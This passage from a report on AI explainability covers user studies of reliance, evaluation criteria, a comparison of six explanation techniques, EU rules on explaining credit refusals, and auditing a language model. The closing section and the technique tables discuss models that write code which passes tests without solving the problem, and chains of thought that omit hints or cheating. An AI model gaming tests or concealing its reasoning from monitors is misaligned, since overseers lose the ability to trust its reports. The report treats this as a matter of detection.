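The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell the two apart. But people who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly as people who saw the two-sided arguments, and each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six percentage points may be due to chance. The participants rated full reasoning and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, so ratings again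 didn't match performance.

### When physicians change their minds

To measure warranted reliance more directly, researchers can ask people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology physicians, who each answered 16 questions. After giving an initial answer, the physicians saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and gave a final answer. The researchers calculated two rates:

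reliance on the AI = (switched to the AI's correct answer) / (wrong at first when the AI was right)

self-reliance = (kept their own correct answer) / (right at first when the AI was wrong)

Ideally, both would be 100 per cent. Someone who always copied the AI would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They scored 64.3 per cent for reliance on the AI and 64.6 per cent for self-reliance, so they were not simply copying. But the rates depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it.

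The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. They also did not test the same answers without citations. The citations are justifications rather than accounts of how the model reached its answer, but a physician who uses them to decide whether to trust the model faces the same risk. By contrast, Palod and colleagues cite an experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. The effect of sources may depend on whether people can see that a source doesn't support the answer.

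### Catching and correcting mistakes

Making a model simple enough to read does not necessarily make its mistakes easier to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first three, the model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. For each apartment in the main comparisons, every version of the model predicted the same price, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

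People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, and in the first experiment they also reported slightly more confidence in the model. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though the model's estimates for ordinary apartments were better than their own.

To test whether people could detect the model's errors, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who saw the model's formula, which showed this, corrected the price less than people who did not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a warning that the layout was unusual, and the difference between the two groups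 disappeared. There was also no difference in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. A bank could likewise ask its officers to assess an application before showing them the model's decision.

Doctors also have trouble correcting wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

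Correctability requires people to fix an error as well as find it. A loan officer might notice that a model wrongly refused a loan but be unable to tell it what to change. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) separately measures how often users correctly judge a language model's answer as right or wrong, and how often their feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer.

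Most of these experiments also provide little evidence about what people learn over time. Bansal's participants found out after each decision whether they had been right, but they spent only about 15 minutes on the task. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI gave participants such feedback, and three of those 10 tracked how participants' use of the AI changed. A loan officer who uses the same model for years and finds out which borrowers repaid may learn when to doubt the model, with or without explanations.

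## Criteria for comparing the explainability of AI techniques

An explanation can pass a faithfulness test without helping a loan officer spot bad decisions, so anyone comparing techniques has to choose which properties to compare. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where one speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications.

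Some explainability criteria are the same property under different names. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, point out that "stability" in one list is "continuity" in another. The same name can also refer to different properties. "Completeness", for example, can mean how many cases an explanation covers or how much of the model's behaviour it describes.

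### The published lists

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, drew twelve properties from earlier work:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
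| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | Whether it helps to answer "why not?" and "what if?" |
| Covariate complexity | Whether its features, and the way they interact, make sense to people |
| Compactness | How short it is |
| Composition | How it is organised and presented |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about probability |
| Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
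| Coherence | How well it fits what people already know and believe |
| Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or correct it |

A review of 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 found that a third evaluated their own methods with only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Some 58 per cent included a quantitative evaluation, and 22 per cent included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the papers with user studies, or about 5 per cent of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

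Most papers that measured any of the twelve properties measured only one or two. Coherence, also called plausibility, was among the most commonly measured. But an accurate explanation can have low coherence, as when a model tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and the explanation highlights the snow.

The four principles from Phillips and colleagues are broader. A system should provide an explanation, the explanation should be understandable to its audience, it should be accurate, and the system should operate only within its knowledge limits. The last principle is the main addition. For example, a bird classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird. If the photograph shows a bird but is too blurred, the classifier should report that it cannot identify the species instead of guessing. This principle applies more to the system than to its explanations,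 but it matters here because an explanation can make a worthless answer look sound.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts automatic measures of explanation quality, drawn from the 362 publications that introduced them, into 41 groups. It uses seven criteria. Fidelity combines Nauta's correctness and completeness. Consistency and continuity mean much the same as in Nauta's list, parsimony means brevity, and plausibility means agreement with human expectations. Coverage is whether a method can explain every case, and efficiency is how quickly it runs and how many kinds of model it works for.

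Of the 41 groups, 18 directly measure fidelity and only one measures efficiency. The review found only two groups that researchers had applied to explanations in ordinary language, although it describes another 15 as adaptable. Its search ended in January 2025, so it does not cover more recent tests of language models' self-explanations.

Dembinsky and colleagues also suggest an order of importance. Fidelity comes first, because without it an explanation could be arbitrary. Consistency and continuity come next, followed by parsimony and plausibility, while coverage and efficiency are a bonus. They accept that the order may change with the application.

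Stumpf and colleagues start from the application, because a technique can rarely do well on every criterion at once. An auditor needs explanations that are faithful, stable and available for many cases, but does not need to measure how well people and the AI perform together. A developer who wants to improve a model needs to know whether explanations help people make better corrections. For a system that screens job applicants, feature scores may help a watchdog check whether it uses protected attributes, while a rejected applicant would probably prefer a counterfactual.

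Even the term "faithful" can be misleading. At the same seminar, Peter Clark defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for a conclusion, whether or not the argument reflects what the model did. He calls the argument faithful if the model, when questioned, accepts its facts and inferences. Such an argument is a justification by the usual definition, and it could pass Clark's test without describing the model's rationale.

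### Eight criteria

The lists overlap enough to reduce them to eight criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output.
- **Completeness:** how much of that process it covers.
- **Stability:** whether it stays much the same when a small change to the input makes no difference to the model's behaviour.
- **Intelligibility:** whether its intended readers understand it correctly.
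- **Size:** how much they have to read.
- **Usefulness:** whether it helps them do their task.
- **Cost:** how much time, computing and labour it takes to produce.
- **Access:** whether the technique needs only the model's outputs or also its weights and activations.

The cost and access criteria come mainly from Dembinsky's "efficiency". Most of the others resemble requirements that Moore and Paris set for expert systems in 1991. Plausibility is not a criterion because it makes people more likely to accept an explanation whether or not it is true. If plausibility also helps them understand the explanation or do their work, that benefit counts under intelligibility or usefulness.

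### Where the criteria conflict

A shorter explanation is often less complete. In the loan model with three yes-or-no features, Carl has a low income and high debts, and either is enough for a refusal. "Your debts are too high" is short and true, but if Carl pays off his debts, the bank will refuse him again because of his income. The longer explanation gives both reasons, so Carl would know that paying off his debts is not enough.

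A shorter explanation is sometimes better. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the American weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It doesn't explain why forecasters issued the warning, but stopping to read about wind patterns would leave people less time to reach shelter.

Stability can conflict with faithfulness. When the Florida rule list uses different rules for two very similar people, faithful explanations of the two decisions must also differ, which would lower their score on a stability test.

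Some lists also require that two models that always give the same outputs get the same explanation. This is reasonable for a method that examines only inputs and outputs, since it cannot tell the models apart. But a faithful explanation of how a program multiplies must depend on whether the program calculates the answer or has memorised it, so Dembinsky and colleagues leave this requirement out of their definition of consistency.

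A company may limit what it explains to protect a proprietary system. Phillips and colleagues warn that people could combine several explanations to work out how such a system operates. With the toy lending formula, one explanation would be enough. An applicant who learns that her income of 50 added 20 points and her debts of 20 subtracted 14 can divide to get the bank's weights, 0.4 and −0.7.

### Six techniques compared

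The tables below apply the eight criteria to six techniques. "Untested" means the studies in earlier sections did not measure the property. The first table covers how each explanation relates to the model.

| Technique | Faithfulness | Completeness | Stability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | High, if the program saves its steps as it runs | Covers the steps but not the reasons for the rules | Untested | The program, with tracing built in |
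| Small decision tree | Exact, because the tree is the model | Covers the path to the answer but not why training produced it | Untested for trees; similar rule lists changed with the training data | The tree has to replace the original model |
| Shapley attribution | Exact for a stated baseline, but a poor guide to the effect of changing an input | Accounts for the whole score but hides how features interact | Rankings of correlated features often flipped between training runs | Outputs only |
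| Analysis of internals | Interventions support some of the mechanisms found | Low; attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | Features can change when researchers retrain the tool | Weights and activations |
| Chain of thought | Mixed; models acknowledged 40 to 90 per cent of the hints that changed their answers | Can leave out a decisive factor | Mentions of a hint varied between samples | Text only |
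| Trained self-report | Moderate; mentions of random words correlated with their influence at 0.40 to 0.54 | Mostly limited to the kinds of factor used in training | Untested | Weights for training, then text only |

The second table covers what each technique is like to use.

| Technique | Intelligibility | Size | Usefulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | English sentences, but users can misread a term | One rule at a time, on request | Doctors wanted explanations; effect on their decisions untested | Little to produce, but people have to write the rules |
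| Small decision tree | Good, if the inputs mean something to the reader | Ten questions per case for a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints | Untested for trees; seeing a simple price formula did not help people correct its error | Free to produce, but the tree may be less accurate than a black box |
| Shapley attribution | Easy to misread without the baseline | One number per feature | Explanations of this general kind added little to the AI's answer | High for exact values; software usually estimates them |
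| Analysis of internals | Usually needs a specialist | Often hundreds of features for one prompt | Helped developers find faulty training data; untested with other users | High, with a lot of labelling by hand |
| Chain of thought | Plain language, but people rated it poorly for understanding how the model reached its answer | Often long | People judged slightly more answers correctly; a monitoring model detected 99 per cent of runs that used a planted clue | Low, if the model writes one anyway |
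| Trained self-report | Plain language; readers' understanding untested | Short | Untested with people | Many experiments before training, little afterwards |

The two most faithful techniques require developers to build the system in a particular form, and nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. The techniques that work on large language models produce explanations that are either hard to read or only partly faithful. The biggest gaps in the evidence are about usefulness, even though explanations are usually meant to help someone.

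The figures for different techniques can't be ranked against each other. The 40 to 90 per cent for chains of thought is how often models acknowledged hints, while the correlations for trained self-reports also fall when a report mentions words that had no influence. The studies used different models too. A fair comparison would apply both techniques to the same model and the same planted factors.

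### Why one overall score misleads

A single score can mislead a buyer choosing between explanation tools. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a method that explains every image by naming the same concept. Its explanations are perfectly consistent, continuous and brief. They are also available for every image and take almost no computation to produce, so the method gets full marks on five of the seven criteria. Its average would be at least 71 per cent, even though it doesn't explain why the model classified a particular image as it did.

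A harmonic mean would catch this case, because a zero for faithfulness makes the whole score zero. But evaluators would still have to decide how much each criterion should count. Suppose one tool scores 9 out of 10 for faithfulness and 3 for intelligibility, and another scores 2 and 10. Their ordinary averages are both 6. Counting faithfulness twice gives 7 and 4.7, which puts the first tool ahead. The second tool leads if intelligibility is counted twice instead, with 7.3 to the first tool's 5. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine measures, and few measures with a clear threshold for a good explanation.

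Scores can also be misleading. Velmurugan and colleagues note that one popular fidelity test often gives different results when its settings change. Software that generates counterfactuals often searches for small, plausible changes, so a high score on those criteria may only show that the search worked.

It seems better to set a minimum for each criterion that is essential to a particular use, reject the techniques that fall short, and compare the rest on the other criteria. That way, a technique can't make up for false explanations by making them very readable. Someone still has to choose the minimums, but at least that choice is visible.

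### Refusing a loan

The law sets some of the minimum standards that a bank's explanations must meet. In case C-203/22, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data were used and how. Stating how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate, but handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in certain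 decisions, and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that an amendment postponed the rules that classify systems like these as high-risk, and the requirements for them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since August 2026, but it may have little practical effect until December 2027 because it depends on that classification.

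The bank's network refused an applicant mainly because of her postcode. Before explaining the network, the bank could train a small decision tree or rule list on the same records and compare its accuracy with the network's. Simple models are often nearly as accurate on tabular data. If this one is, the bank can use it instead, and every explanation will be exact. Anyone reading the tree would also see that it uses postcodes, and the bank's managers would have to decide whether to defend that.

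If the simple model is much less accurate, the bank may decide to keep the network. It can then search for a counterfactual and run the altered application through the network to check that the decision changes. It should look for changes the applicant could realistically make. Nauta and colleagues describe measures that assign a penalty to each change, with an infinite penalty for impossible ones such as becoming younger.

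However, a counterfactual can be true and still leave out the main reason. Perhaps the network would have approved her if her debts had been £15,000 lower, because that would have outweighed the postcode. She could act on this, but she would not learn that an identical applicant from another district would have got the loan. The court's standard covers which data the assessment used and how, so a counterfactual about debts alone probably falls short of it. The bank should also change each main factor separately, including the postcode, and tell her which changes reversed the decision. Two factors can each be enough for a refusal, as in Carl's case, so it should also test some combinations.

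A language model could turn these results into a readable letter, but the bank should not ask it to supply the reasons unless the bank checks them in the same way.

Under the principle of knowledge limits, the bank should pass an application to a loan officer if it is unlike anything in the training records.

### Auditing a language model

A developer might want to know whether its language model cheats on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. No small decision tree can replace this model, but the developer has full access to its weights, and the explanations can be long because their readers are specialists. Stumpf's criteria for auditors suggest that it matters most here that the explanations are faithful and cover many cases.

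Chains of thought are a sensible place to start because they already exist for every task, and a second model can search them for signs of cheating. If the model being tested cheats on 1 per cent of tasks, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one instance. But the chain of thought may not reveal the cheating. If it does so half the time, the developer needs about 600 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an instance.

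If this kind of cheating never appears in the model's chain of thought, no sample is large enough to reveal it. The developer therefore needs tests that don't depend on the chain of thought, such as running the model's code on hidden tests or planting an opportunity to cheat and checking whether the model cheats. These tests also show how often the chain of thought omits cheating, which makes the results of the wider search easier to interpret.

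Analyzing a model's internals takes too many resources to do on every task, but it may help with the suspicious ones. If a feature seems to represent "passing the tests without solving the problem", the developer can suppress it and see whether the cheating stops. Trained self-reports could suggest further cases to examine. They are weaker evidence that the model is safe, because they may miss kinds of cheating their training did not cover.
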